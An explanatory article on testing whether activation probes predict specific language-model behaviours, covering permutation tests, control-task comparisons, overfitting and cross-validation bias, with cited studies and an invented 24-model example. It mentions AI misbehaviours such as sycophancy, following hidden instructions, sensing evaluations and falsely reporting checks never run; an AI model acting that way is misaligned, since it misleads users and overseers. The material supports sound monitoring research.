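# Shuffle-label and control-task tests of whether a probe predicts a specific behaviour

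## What it means to say that a probe predicts a behaviour

A language model works out its next word in stages. The text enters as numbers and passes through a stack of layers, and each layer hands the next one a long list of numbers for every token (a word or a piece of a word). These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. A probe is a simple predictor, often a linear one, that researchers train on activations and then apply without changing the model. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and returns a single score:

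score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Here the h's are the activations at one place in the model, often several thousand of them. Training means choosing the weights w and the constant b so that the scores match known answers on a set of examples. With thousands of weights, a probe can fit chance patterns in those examples, so researchers test it on held-out data, meaning examples not used in training.

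Researchers first used probes to find out where a network holds particular information. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers later turned them into safety monitors. Probes are attractive largely because they need little extra computation. A probe reuses numbers the model has already computed, while the usual alternative is to have a second language model read the whole output.

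The probes discussed here predict what a model will do, such as refuse a request or flatter the user. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and compliance on the next. The natural thing to predict is therefore a behaviour rate, the share of a unit's sampled outputs that show the behaviour. A unit is one row of the analysis, which may be a prompt, a checkpoint (a copy of a model saved partway through training) or a whole model. Each unit has one probe score and one rate for each behaviour.

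### Why researchers want such probes

Behaviour rates are slow to measure directly. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) measured them for six behaviours in four reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The behaviours included refusal, sycophancy (siding with a user who is wrong) and obedience to instructions hidden in a document. The team sampled ten responses to each prompt and found that between 23% and 88% of prompts, depending on the model and the behaviour, produced the behaviour in some responses but not others. They then cut responses off after each sentence and had the model finish the text ten more times from every cut, which gave a rate for each step of the reasoning. Small differences in wording could change the rate. In one example, the model complied 70% of the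 time when the response opened with "Okay, so I need to", but only 40% of the time when it opened with "Alright, so I need to".

Under this scheme, a fifty-sentence response requires five hundred completions, which is manageable for research but impractical for a live service. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) puts the general requirement at dozens to hundreds of fresh runs per query, each involving thousands of passes through the model. Kortukov and colleagues therefore trained a linear probe to estimate the rate from the activations at the end of each sentence. On held-out data, it picked the more likely outcome 64% to 91% of the time. Its estimates of the rate were rougher, off by an average of 0.1 to 0.2 for most of the free-form behaviours and 0.2 to 0.3 for multiple-choice questions, but still better than always guessing the average.

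Kortukov and colleagues also trained a probe only on activations from finished answers, where the behaviour had already happened. It forecast badly when they applied it to earlier reasoning. Recognising sycophancy in a text evidently differs from predicting it, so a probe that does the first well may be of little use for the second. To steer behaviour with forecasts, the team let a model draft several candidates for each sentence and kept the one that a slightly more flexible forecasting probe scored best. In one model, this cut the rate of short-sighted choices (taking a smaller reward now over a larger one later) from 46% to 5%, or raised it to 89% when they steered the other way.

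Probes can predict behaviour even earlier, before the model has produced any output. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) applied a probe to the activations at the last token of the prompt and had it abstain when its confidence was low. The probe made a prediction in 83% of cases on a set of harmful and harmless requests, but in only about 15% on one set of partly unanswerable questions. When it did predict whether the model would answer or decline, it was right over 90% of the time. It did worse on prompts that led to long outputs, and it could not predict whether the model's answer would be incorrect, which would require knowledge the model lacks.

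Activations can help predict a model's behaviour even when its written reasoning is available. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) used a linear probe trained on 100 examples to predict whether a model's final response to a harmful request would be unsafe. The probe did better than graduate students, and better than GPT-4.1 did from the written reasoning.

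### Correlation and chance

The studies above use prompts or reasoning steps as their units and can collect a great many of them, but a researcher who compares whole models has far fewer units. For example, one analysis in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) uses 15 models, with one row per model. Its predictor was the models' own description of their intentions rather than a probe, but the data have the same layout. When the outcome is a rate and there are only a couple of dozen rows, researchers usually use a correlation to summarise how well the predictor fits.

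Pearson's correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line. Write sᵢ for the probe score of unit i and yᵢ for its behaviour rate, and let s̄ and ȳ be the averages over all units. Then

r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

The value runs from −1 to 1. It is positive when units with above-average scores tend to have above-average rates, and near zero when there is no straight-line relation. Spearman's correlation is the same calculation with each number replaced by its rank (lowest, second lowest and so on). It measures only how closely the two orderings agree, and one extreme unit affects it less.

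To test a correlation, we compare it with what we would expect under a null hypothesis, which here is that scores and rates are unrelated. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis, and every other assumption in the calculation, were true. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) stresses that a p-value of 0.01 does not mean the null hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true, because the calculation assumes that it is true. A small p-value means that the data would be unusual if all the assumptions held, but it does not identify which assumption is wrong. One of those assumptions is that nobody chose the analysis after seeing its results.

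### Three claims of rising strength

A researcher who writes that a probe predicts sycophancy may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the next.

The most modest claim is one of association, that the score tracks the behaviour rate better than chance. Chance alone can produce a correlation, especially when there are few units. With two units, the correlation is always exactly 1 or −1 (unless there is a tie), whatever the probe measures. Strong chance correlations become less likely with more units, but even two unrelated lists of 24 numbers will almost never have a correlation of exactly zero. The shuffle-label null repeatedly reassigns the rates to the units at random to estimate what correlations chance produces.

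The next claim, specificity, is that the score tracks this behaviour and not a general signal. A general signal is anything in the activations that predicts many behaviours, such as the model's family, the style of the prompt or an overall tendency to misbehave. A probe that reads one of these can beat chance by a wide margin without tracking the behaviour it is named after.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found a similar problem in a probe meant to tell whether a prompt came from a test of the model or from an ordinary user. Researchers commonly train such probes on benchmark questions against chat messages, and her probe separated these almost perfectly. But when she rewrote ordinary users' messages in the layout of a benchmark, for example as multiple-choice questions, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests, and it never labelled conversational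 test items as tests. The probe had learned to detect layout. Rewriting the messages in a formal, academic tone made almost no difference, so formality was not the cue. When Devbunova trained a new probe on data in which layout no longer indicated purpose, the error on the rewritten messages fell to 7.2%. Her experiment covers a single model and concerns kinds of prompt rather than rates of behaviour, but it shows the same problem. No test against chance would have exposed the original probe, because its success on the usual data was not due to chance.

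*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) reports that a probe for harmful behaviour trained on one fine-tuned model (a model given extra training on a narrow set of data) also worked well on others. But it did not reliably predict how the models assessed themselves, and a probe for self-assessment did not reliably predict harmful behaviour. A probe that works across models can therefore still fail to predict a different target. The control-task null tests for this kind of difference by comparing how well the probe fits the target's rates with how well it fits the rates of a different behaviour.

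The strongest claim is that the model relies on the information the probe decodes when it produces the behaviour. Correlations cannot establish this, however large they are. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. If activations at some layer predict refusal, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer may not compute it, because an earlier layer could encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. Telling these possibilities apart requires changing the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes too.

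There are two broad ways to test whether a model uses the information a probe finds. One is to delete the information and see whether the model performs worse, as *Amnesic Probing* (2020) does. The other is to push the activations along the probe's direction, as Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* with five models and four kinds of yes-or-no question. Their probes predicted the final answer before any reasoning had begun, very well on three of the four tasks and less well on logical deduction, where the models had most to gain from reasoning. Pushing along the probe's direction then often flipped the answer. An equally large push in a random direction at right angles to it also flipped answers, though less often, and its flip rate tended to level off around 50%, about what guessing would produce. The evidence that the models use the information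 is therefore how much more often the probe's direction flipped answers than the random one did, and a raw count of flips would have overstated it.

A successful intervention does not show that a probe is specific to one behaviour. Suppose a probe detects a general tendency to misbehave, and the model relies on that tendency. Increasing it would raise the rate of the target behaviour and many others. The claims are therefore not strictly a ladder, because a researcher who has shown use still has to show that the effect is confined to the behaviour in the probe's name. Neither null can test the use claim, since both work only with scores and rates and do not intervene on the model.

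### An invented example

This example and its numbers are fictional. A team has 24 versions of one language model, each fine-tuned on different data. The target behaviour is false reporting, meaning that the output mentions a check the model never ran. A control behaviour is a different behaviour, measured on the same units, that a specific probe should predict less well than the target. Here it is sycophancy, meaning that the output endorses a factual mistake in the user's message.

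The team trained its probe on other models and other prompts. It computed one probe score for each of the 24 models and fixed those scores before anyone had seen the models' behaviour rates. It then sampled 50 outputs from each model, on prompts that allowed both behaviours, and recorded whether each output showed each behaviour. If 15 of a model's 50 outputs contain a false report, its target rate is 0.30. This rate is only an estimate, because a model that would report falsely 30% of the time in the long run can easily do so in 24% or 36% of a sample of 50.

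The resulting table has 24 rows and three columns: the probe score, the target rate and the control rate. The Pearson correlations between the columns are as follows.

| Columns compared | Correlation (invented) |
|---|---|
| Probe score and false-reporting rate (target) | 0.62 |
| Probe score and sycophancy rate (control) | 0.35 |
| False-reporting rate and sycophancy rate | 0.50 |

The team would like to announce a probe for false reporting. But 24 models is a small sample, so the correlation of 0.62 may be luck. Even if the association is real, the bottom row shows that models that report falsely also tend to be sycophantic, so the probe may be detecting bad behaviour in general. The three correlations alone do not show which of these explanations is right.

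## How shuffling labels shows what chance can produce

Randomly reassigning the false-reporting rates among the 24 invented models leaves the scores and rates unchanged as sets of numbers but breaks any link between them, so any remaining correlation is due to chance. The shuffle-label null is the set of correlations from thousands of these reassignments. Statisticians call this procedure a permutation test.

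### The procedure

The probe scores stay fixed throughout.

1. Compute the correlation r between the n probe scores and the n behaviour rates.
2. Put the rates in a random order, with every order equally likely, and hand them out to the units again.
3. Compute the correlation r* between the untouched scores and the reordered rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B shuffled correlations.
5. Count b, the number of shuffled correlations at least as extreme as r, and report

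p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

"At least as extreme" means different things in two-sided and one-sided tests. A two-sided test counts every shuffle in which r* is at least as far from zero as r, in either direction. A one-sided test counts only shuffles in which r* is at least as high as r, and it is legitimate only if the researcher committed to a positive correlation before seeing the data. If the researcher picks the direction afterwards, a test with a claimed error rate of 5% has an actual rate of about 10%. The p-values below are two-sided unless the text says otherwise.

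In the invented example, the team runs 9,999 shuffles. Eleven of them give a correlation of 0.62 or more in either direction, so p = (11 + 1)/(9,999 + 1) = 0.0012. The team then repeats the test with the sycophancy rates, where the real correlation was 0.35. In that test, 932 shuffles give a correlation at least that strong in either direction, so p = 0.093. Only the first correlation is significant at the usual 5% level.

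The team can keep the same scores for every shuffle because it fixed them before anyone had seen the rates. If it had used these rates to train the probe or to choose which layer of the model to read, it would have had to repeat that training or choice for every shuffle.

### Four units, worked in full

With very few units, one can list every possible order instead of drawing orders at random. For example, four models might have probe scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and behaviour rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the rates to the models, and these give eleven different correlations.

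| Correlation | Number of orderings |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.0 | 2 |
| −0.2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 4 |
| −0.6 | 1 |
| −0.8 | 3 |
| −1.0 | 1 |

If the real data show a perfect match, only one of the 24 orderings does as well, so the one-sided p-value is 1/24 = 0.042. Four of the 24 orderings reach a correlation of at least 0.8, so even a correlation that high has a one-sided p-value of 4/24 = 0.17. Only a perfect match gets below 0.05. A two-sided test also counts the perfectly reversed ordering, which raises the lowest possible p-value to 2/24 = 0.083, so no probe could pass a two-sided test at the 0.05 level on these four models.

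### Why the formula adds one

A p-value estimated from random shuffles should never be zero. Zero would mean that chance could never produce the observed result, yet the observed order is itself one of the orders that chance could have produced. The obvious estimate is b/B, the share of shuffles that did at least as well as the real data, but it can give exactly zero, which is one sign that it is flawed. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, complain that published genetics research often uses this formula, as do many software packages.

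The correct formula follows from a ranking argument. If the null hypothesis is true, the real correlation is one more chance correlation, like the B shuffled ones. When all B + 1 are ranked from most to least extreme, the real one is equally likely to land in any position, so the number of shuffles that beat or match it is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to B. The probability that this number is b or lower is (b + 1)/(B + 1), which is the p-value when b shuffles beat or match the real correlation. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives a proof and notes that the extra 1 comes from adding the original, unshuffled order to the list of shuffles.

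Phipson and Smyth also worked out how often b/B misleads. If a researcher declares a result significant whenever b/B is at or below a threshold α, the true rate of false positives is

(⌊αB⌋ + 1) / (B + 1)

where ⌊αB⌋ is αB rounded down. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 5%, this comes to 2/21, or 9.5%, nearly double the advertised rate. With 1,000 shuffles, it is 5.1%, and the error hardly matters for a single test. It matters a great deal when someone runs many tests. In Phipson and Smyth's example, a laboratory tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 of them will get a p-value of exactly zero. The usual corrections for running many tests multiply each p-value by some factor, which does nothing to a zero. A team that screened thousands of pairs of probes and behaviours would run into the same trouble.

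The corrected formula, (b + 1)/(B + 1), is slightly conservative. It gives a value a little larger than the exact p-value because random shuffles sometimes repeat one another or restore the original order. With 24 different rates there are about 6 × 10²³ possible orders, so the difference is negligible.

The smallest p-value the formula can return is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.01 for 99 shuffles and 0.0001 for 9,999. Running more shuffles lowers this minimum, but only up to a point. In *Beyond Perfect Scores*, which applies label shuffling to medical classifiers, Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis (2026) note that the p-value can never fall below one divided by the number of distinct ways to arrange the labels. For the four models above, that limit is 1/24.

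### Where the guarantee comes from

The idea goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who in 1935 described an experiment to test a woman's claim that she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. The experimenter prepares eight cups, four of each kind, and serves them in random order. There are 70 ways to choose which four cups had milk first, so a guesser names the right four with probability 1/70, or 1.4%. Getting at least three of the four right by guessing is much more likely, with probability 17/70, or about 24%.

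Hemerik and Goeman (2020), in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea*, argue that the tea test differs from most tests that shuffle data. The experimenter put the cups in random order, so the 1/70 follows from the design. A year after describing the tea test, Fisher imagined someone measuring 100 Englishmen and 100 Frenchmen to ask whether the two populations differ in height. Nationality isn't assigned at random, so comparing the real difference in average height with the differences after shuffling makes sense only if, under the null hypothesis, all 200 heights would behave like draws from a single population.

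Tests of probes resemble the second case. Nobody randomly assigns behaviour rates to models, so the shuffle's validity depends on the assumption that the labels are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged if the null hypothesis is true. Here, if the probe score is unrelated to the rate, the rates were as likely to fall on the 24 models in any other order as in the one the team saw. Exchangeability holds if the models are independent draws from the same source, but it can fail if, for example, several of them are near-copies of one another.

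The list of correlations from every possible ordering of the rates is the same whichever ordering the team observed, because reordering the rates again only produces an ordering already included. If the null hypothesis is true, exchangeability makes the observed correlation a random pick from this list. Its chance of being among the most extreme 5% is therefore 5%, or a little less if ties prevent a cut at exactly 5%. Statisticians call a test with this property exact. The argument works for any number of units and does not require the scores or rates to follow a bell curve.

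The proof that a shuffle test is valid requires that every ordering be allowed. Hemerik and Goeman warn about "balanced" shuffles, used in some published studies, which move exactly half of each group into the other. Applying one balanced shuffle after another may not give a balanced shuffle, so the proof no longer applies. In practice, such tests tend to produce far too many false positives. Discarding shuffles because they look too much like the original order risks the same mistake.

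Edwin Pitman applied the method to correlations in 1937. His *Notes on Non-Parametric Statistical Inference* works through an example with five pairs of numbers whose correlation is −0.87. Five values can be paired with five others in 120 ways. Ignoring sign, the observed correlation is the sixth strongest of the 120, so p = 6/120 = 0.05. Fisher and Pitman both had in mind a complete list of orderings, which soon becomes impossible to write out as the number of values grows. According to Phipson and Smyth, Meyer Dwass was the first to study random selections of orderings, in 1957.

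### How large chance correlations get

A researcher can estimate what the shuffles will produce before running any. Over all possible orderings, r has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/(n − 1) for any scores and rates, as long as neither list is constant.

We can see why by rescaling both lists. We subtract the average score from each score, then divide by the square root of the sum of squared differences from that average. This gives u₁, …, uₙ, which add up to 0 and whose squares add up to 1. Rescaling the rates the same way gives v₁, …, vₙ. The correlation after a shuffle is the sum of the products uᵢv*ᵢ, where v*ᵢ is the rescaled rate that unit i receives.

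Each unit is equally likely to receive any of the v's, and they average 0, so the mean of r* is 0. The variance is then the average of r*², and squaring the sum gives two kinds of term:

- Terms with the same unit twice, uᵢ²v*ᵢ². The average of v*ᵢ² is 1/n, and the uᵢ² add up to 1, so together these terms contribute 1/n.
- Terms with two different units, uᵢuⱼv*ᵢv*ⱼ. Because the v's add up to 0, the average of v*ᵢv*ⱼ is −1/[n(n − 1)]. The products uᵢuⱼ add up to −1 for the same reason. Together these terms contribute 1/[n(n − 1)].

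The total is 1/n + 1/[n(n − 1)] = 1/(n − 1). This matches the four-model table, where the variance of the 24 correlations is exactly 1/3. The same formula applies to Spearman's correlation.

Pitman went further and found an approximation to the whole distribution. For large n, the shuffled correlations follow a curve whose height at r is proportional to (1 − r²)^((n − 4)/2). The usual textbook test of a correlation uses the same curve but derives it by assuming that the data follow a bell curve. The approximation gives these limits:

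| Units (n) | Standard deviation of shuffled r | Approximate two-sided 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| 24 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

With ten models, a correlation of 0.6 is not enough to rule out chance at the 5% level, while with a hundred prompts, 0.2 is just about enough. The threshold is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many models or prompts.

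The last column shows a quantile, the value that one in twenty shuffles exceed, rather than the most that chance can produce. Of the 9,999 shuffles in the invented example, about 500 will land beyond 0.40, and the most extreme will probably be near 0.7. One possible ordering gives the highest rate to the model with the highest score, the second-highest rate to the model with the second-highest score, and so on. If the two lists have similar shapes, that ordering brings r close to 1. Nobody will ever draw it by chance from 6 × 10²³ orderings, but it is still part of the null distribution. The test therefore depends on how many shuffles do as well as the real data, not on whether any single one does. The largest shuffled correlation mostly reflects how many shuffles the researcher ran.

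### Rare behaviours

Pitman's approximation requires two quantities to be small. The first is the skewness (lopsidedness) of the scores times the skewness of the rates, divided by √n. The second is a similar product for how heavy the tails of the two lists are, divided by n. Behaviour rates can easily break these conditions, because many of the behaviours that safety researchers care about are rare.

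Suppose only two of the 24 models ever show the behaviour, both at a rate of 2%. Swapping equal rates changes nothing, so shuffles differ only in which two models get the nonzero rates. There are 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 such pairs, so the 24! possible orderings produce only 276 distinct shuffles.

The null distribution now depends heavily on the scores. If the 24 scores are evenly spaced, the 276 possible pairs of models yield only 45 different correlations. The highest is only 0.48, which a probe would reach by giving its two highest scores to the two offending models. That would still be a very strong result, with a two-sided p-value of 2/276, or about 0.007.

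Suppose instead that 23 of the models have the same score and one scores far higher. If that model is one of the two offenders, the correlation is 0.69, and the textbook formula gives a p-value of about 0.0002. But 23 of the 276 possible pairs include the high-scoring model, and all of them give a correlation of 0.69, while the other 253 give −0.06. The real p-value is therefore 23/276, or 0.083. The smooth curve behind the table of limits fits this null distribution very poorly because the distribution has only two values.

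Shuffling handles both cases correctly because every shuffle keeps the actual scores and rates. But with so few distinct shuffles, it is better to list them all than to draw at random. Phipson and Smyth give a comparable case with 252 distinct shuffles. If a researcher draws 100 at random and none matches the real data, the formula gives 0.0099, while the exact p-value is 0.0080. The difference is harmless here, but it makes real effects somewhat harder to detect, and listing all 252 avoids it. No method of shuffling can make up for the lack of information in two nonzero rates. To get more information, the team needs more models that show the behaviour, or enough outputs per model to tell a rate of 0.1% from one of 1%.

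### What a small p-value establishes

The null hypothesis is that a unit's probe score and behaviour rate are independent, so knowing the score doesn't help predict the rate. If the p-value is small and the units are exchangeable, the data are evidence against independence. In the invented example, the team can say that false reporting and the probe score are related across its models.

A significant result in a shuffle-label test doesn't show why a probe predicts the labels. Pitman compared the test to a criminal investigation in which the statistician is the main suspect, accused of tying meaningless labels to the data and making it look as if something had happened. A significant result clears the statistician and, in Pitman's words, "fastens the crime on one or more of the other actors," but it doesn't identify which. A probe specific to false reporting and a probe that reads a general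 signal could both produce a p-value of 0.001.

The p-value of 0.093 for sycophancy is also inconclusive. If the true correlation with sycophancy were 0.35, a test on 24 models would miss it about 60% of the time. The result is only weak evidence that the probe is unrelated to sycophancy, so it doesn't show that the probe predicts only false reporting.

Independence is also a stronger condition than zero correlation, and the difference can cause trouble. Imagine that models with middling probe scores all have similar behaviour rates, while models with very high or very low scores have erratic ones, some high and some low. The rates neither rise nor fall with the score on average, so the true correlation is zero, but score and rate are not independent. DiCiccio and Romano (2015), in *Robust Permutation Tests for Correlation and Regression Coefficients*, show that the ordinary shuffle test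 can then reject much more often than 5% of the time. The reason is that a few extreme models have a large influence on r, so r varies more from one sample of models to the next than it does from one shuffle to the next. How much more depends on the quantity

τ² = average of [(s − s̄)²(y − ȳ)²] / [variance of s × variance of y]

which is close to 1 in large samples when score and rate are independent. If τ² is 2, a nominal 5% test on a large sample rejects about 17% of the time. The researcher may even get the direction wrong, and announce a positive correlation when the true one is slightly negative. DiCiccio and Romano's remedy is to divide r by an estimate of τ, both in the real data and in every shuffle. The test remains exact under independence, and in large samples it also becomes a valid test of zero correlation. This costs almost nothing to compute, and it seems worth doing whenever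 a plot of rates against scores fans out at the ends. It may not help much with 24 models, because the guarantee for zero correlation only holds for large samples.

A classifier can detect a real pattern in the data and still predict poorly, so a small p-value is not enough to show that it is useful. In *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests*, Arias, Arratia and Duarte-López (2017) ran 2,331 experiments with eight kinds of classifier on 65 datasets. They computed p-values with the same added 1 and compared them with the F-score, a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. In 7.8% of the experiments, the p-value was below 0.05 but the F-score was under 0.5, which they rated as poor. Only 0.6% had an F-score of 0.9 or more with a p-value above 0.2. With enough units, even a probe with a correlation of 0.05 will pass a shuffle test, though it would hardly be worth deploying.

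*Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (Zhao, 2025) shows how little information a p-value gives once it has reached the lowest value the test can produce. Zhao collected 636 short sentences expressing states of mind from despair to serenity. Each sentence had a hand-assigned score between −5 and 5 and belonged to one of seven ordered categories. Zhao trained probes to recover the scores and categories from five sets of internal representations, four from models built to turn sentences into lists of numbers and one from a layer of the chat model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The test is the same as for behaviour, although these labels describe sentences rather than how often a model does something.

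On held-out sentences, the linear probes explained 63% to 79% of the variance in the scores. Zhao then shuffled the labels 200 times, retraining the probes on each shuffle, and no shuffled result matched the real one for any of the five representations. All ten p-values, five for the scores and five for the categories, were therefore 1/201, or 0.00498. This is the lowest value possible with 200 shuffles, so the p-values don't separate the best representation from the worst. Ten thousand shuffles might have produced smaller p-values, but chance was already an implausible explanation.

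Zhao's paper also includes a comparison without shuffling, which is more informative. A probe trained only on which words and pairs of words each sentence contained, without a language model, accounted for 44% of the variance in the scores. Some of what the other probes detected may therefore be vocabulary. The probes trained on the language models' representations did much better, so those representations clearly add something, but the p-value of 0.00498 doesn't measure how much.

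## Which steps must be repeated on every shuffle

The invented team fixed its probe scores in advance. Researchers often lack a second set of models or prompts, so they use the same rates to train the probe, choose the layer it reads and test it. Shuffling can then give a valid p-value only if they repeat every step that used the rates, using the shuffled rates each time. Otherwise the real and shuffled correlations come from different procedures and can't be fairly ranked together.

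The steps that must be repeated include fitting the probe's weights, setting the penalty on large weights, choosing the layer or token position, and picking the best of several probes. Steps that use only the activations can run once, because shuffling the rates doesn't change their output. Informal decisions are the hardest to repeat. If a researcher drops an odd-looking model after seeing a plot of rates against scores, a program can't redo that judgement on 10,000 shuffled plots, so it is better to set the exclusion rule in advance.

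### How well useless features fit

Suppose the invented team had no other models to train on. It reduces each of the 24 models' activations to ten numbers, fits a linear regression that predicts the false-reporting rates from those numbers, and correlates the fitted values with the same rates. Even if the ten numbers are unrelated to false reporting, the regression will fit some of the chance variation in the rates.

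We can work out how much. R² is the share of the variance in the rates that the regression accounts for, and its square root is the correlation between fitted values and rates. For a single feature, R² is just r², and its average over all orderings is the variance of the shuffled correlations, 1/(n − 1). For k features, we can replace the originals with k uncorrelated combinations of them without changing what the regression can fit (as long as no feature is redundant). With uncorrelated features, R² is the sum of the k squared correlations. Its average over all orderings is therefore

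average R² = k / (n − 1)

With 10 features and 24 models, the average R² is 10/23, or 0.43, a correlation of about 0.66. Ten useless features would typically do better than the 0.62 the team's probe achieved on held-out models. With 23 features, the average reaches 1, because the regression can fit any set of rates exactly. A probe with thousands of weights and no penalty on their size would therefore correlate perfectly with the real rates and with every shuffle of them.

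Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove a similar result for comparisons between two networks. If the networks' activations are unrelated, and each consists of independent, standardised features, the expected sum of the squared covariances between them is dₓd_y/(n − 1), where dₓ and d_y are the numbers of features. Wide networks can therefore appear similar by chance. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they grow. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for width and for reporting the best-matching pair of layers, most of the convergence disappeared on measures of overall similarity, but agreement about which inputs are close neighbours remained.

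This kind of overfitting produces many false positives if the shuffling starts too late. Suppose a team fits its regression to the real rates, keeps the fitted values as its scores, and then shuffles the rates. The scores were fitted to the original ordering, so their correlations with the shuffled rates scatter around zero and the 5% limit is the usual 0.40. If the rates are roughly bell-shaped, a regression on ten useless features will exceed that limit about 98% of the time. If the team instead refits the regression on every shuffle, the limit rises to about 0.82 and the false positive rate returns to 5%. The test is then valid but weak, because a real association has to be very strong to stand out from that much overfitting.

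### Three places to shuffle

A study that reports a "shuffled-label control" may have done any of three things, and they support different conclusions.

| What the researcher shuffles | What runs again each time | What a small p-value means |
|---|---|---|
| The test units' rates, after fixing the probe | Only the correlation | This probe's scores are related to these units' rates |
| The training units' rates only | Training, and any choices based on the training rates | Training on the true rates produced a better probe than training on meaningless ones |
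| All the rates, before any other step | Everything that used the rates | The whole procedure found more than it would if activations and rates were unrelated |

Shuffling after the probe is fixed takes the least computation, but it requires test units that played no part in building the probe. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, worked out how many more examples are needed when data is set aside in a simple case. They train a linear classifier on half the examples from two normally distributed populations, then test whether it beats guessing on the other half. For a weak signal in many dimensions, their formulas imply that this takes about two and a half times as many examples as the best possible test of whether the populations differ. A team with thousands of prompts usually has enough data for this, but a team with 24 models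 may not.

Shuffling only the training rates can give a very different answer from the other two. As an extreme case, suppose the models' activations differ along a single direction. Training can then determine only which end of that direction counts as high, so a probe trained on shuffled rates ranks the test models either in the same order as the real probe or in exact reverse. Its correlation with the true test rates is as strong as the real probe's, ignoring sign, so the two-sided p-value is 1. If the team shuffled the test rates instead, it might get a p-value of 0.001. Both results would be correct, because the scores do track the behaviour but the training labels determined only their sign.

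Shuffling everything at the start is the right choice when the same units are used for both training and testing, as in cross-validation. There, the researcher splits the units into groups called folds, predicts each fold with a probe trained on the others, and scores the predictions all together or fold by fold. For example, Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, tested whether linear probes could read diagnoses and seizures from the internal representations of neural networks pretrained on EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp).

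The headline analysis used four-second segments from 23 children with epilepsy and a network called REVE. For each child in turn, Zare took the other 22 children's segments, compressed REVE's representations to the 200 directions in which they varied most, rescaled them and trained a probe to detect seizures. On the child left out, the probe scored 0.793 on average. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen seizure segment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-seizure segment, so guessing gives 0.5. Zare then shuffled the labels within each child 100 times and repeated all three steps in every fold. The shuffled runs averaged 0.502, with a standard deviation of 0.010, and none reached 0.793, so the p-value was 1/101, or 0.0099. (The compression step doesn't use labels, so with the folds fixed Zare could have run it just once per fold.)

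The result is good evidence that the probe depends on the seizure labels. It is much weaker evidence that pretraining helps, because REVE with random weights scored 0.691, about two-thirds of the way from the shuffled average to the real result.

In another of Zare's analyses, the shuffle test used a different pipeline from the main result. REVE scored 0.767 at telling Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia when the probe was applied to short segments. The shuffle test used one averaged representation per participant, which scored only 0.670 with the real labels. The shuffled scores averaged 0.517 with a standard deviation of 0.106, giving a p-value of 0.099. Their spread was far wider than in the seizure analysis because there were only 59 diagnoses to shuffle. As Zare notes, the p-value applies to the averaged analysis, so it doesn't measure how often chance would produce 0.767.

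Rerunning every step for a thousand shuffles may take minutes for a linear probe on stored activations, but a larger network may need hours for each shuffle. *Feature-Based Time-Series Analysis in R using the theft Package* (2022), which describes software for classifying time series, includes one option that retrains the classifier on shuffled labels and a much faster one that trains nothing and scores random reorderings of the labels against the true ones. It recommends the faster option as a good approximation when all the scoring is on unseen data. This assumes that a probe with nothing to learn will score at chance on held-out data, which is not always true.

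### Why held-out scores can fall below chance

When there are few units, researchers often use leave-one-out cross-validation, in which each fold contains a single unit. This gives every probe as much training data as possible, but it also introduces a bias. The bias is easiest to see with a probe that ignores the activations and predicts each unit's rate as the average rate of the others.

Take the four models with rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The average of the other three is 30% for the first model, 26.7% for the second, 23.3% for the third and 20% for the fourth. The predictions fall as the true rates rise. In general, if n units have an average rate of ȳ, the prediction for unit i is

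(nȳ − yᵢ) / (n − 1)

which goes down by 1/(n − 1) for every unit that yᵢ goes up. The points lie exactly on a downward-sloping line, so the correlation between predictions and true rates is −1, whatever the rates are (unless they are all equal). It is also −1 on every shuffle. A predictor with no information about any individual model thus has a null distribution that sits entirely at −1, a long way from zero.

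Real probes have a milder version of this problem. A probe that gets little useful information from the activations tends to predict the average of its training labels, which is slightly too low whenever the held-out label is high. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, measured the effect by training classifiers on random features and random labels. A fair evaluation should give an AUROC of 0.5, but logistic regression, the usual method for linear probes with yes-or-no labels, averaged 0.23. Two other kinds of classifier, which relied less on the overall average, scored 0.48.

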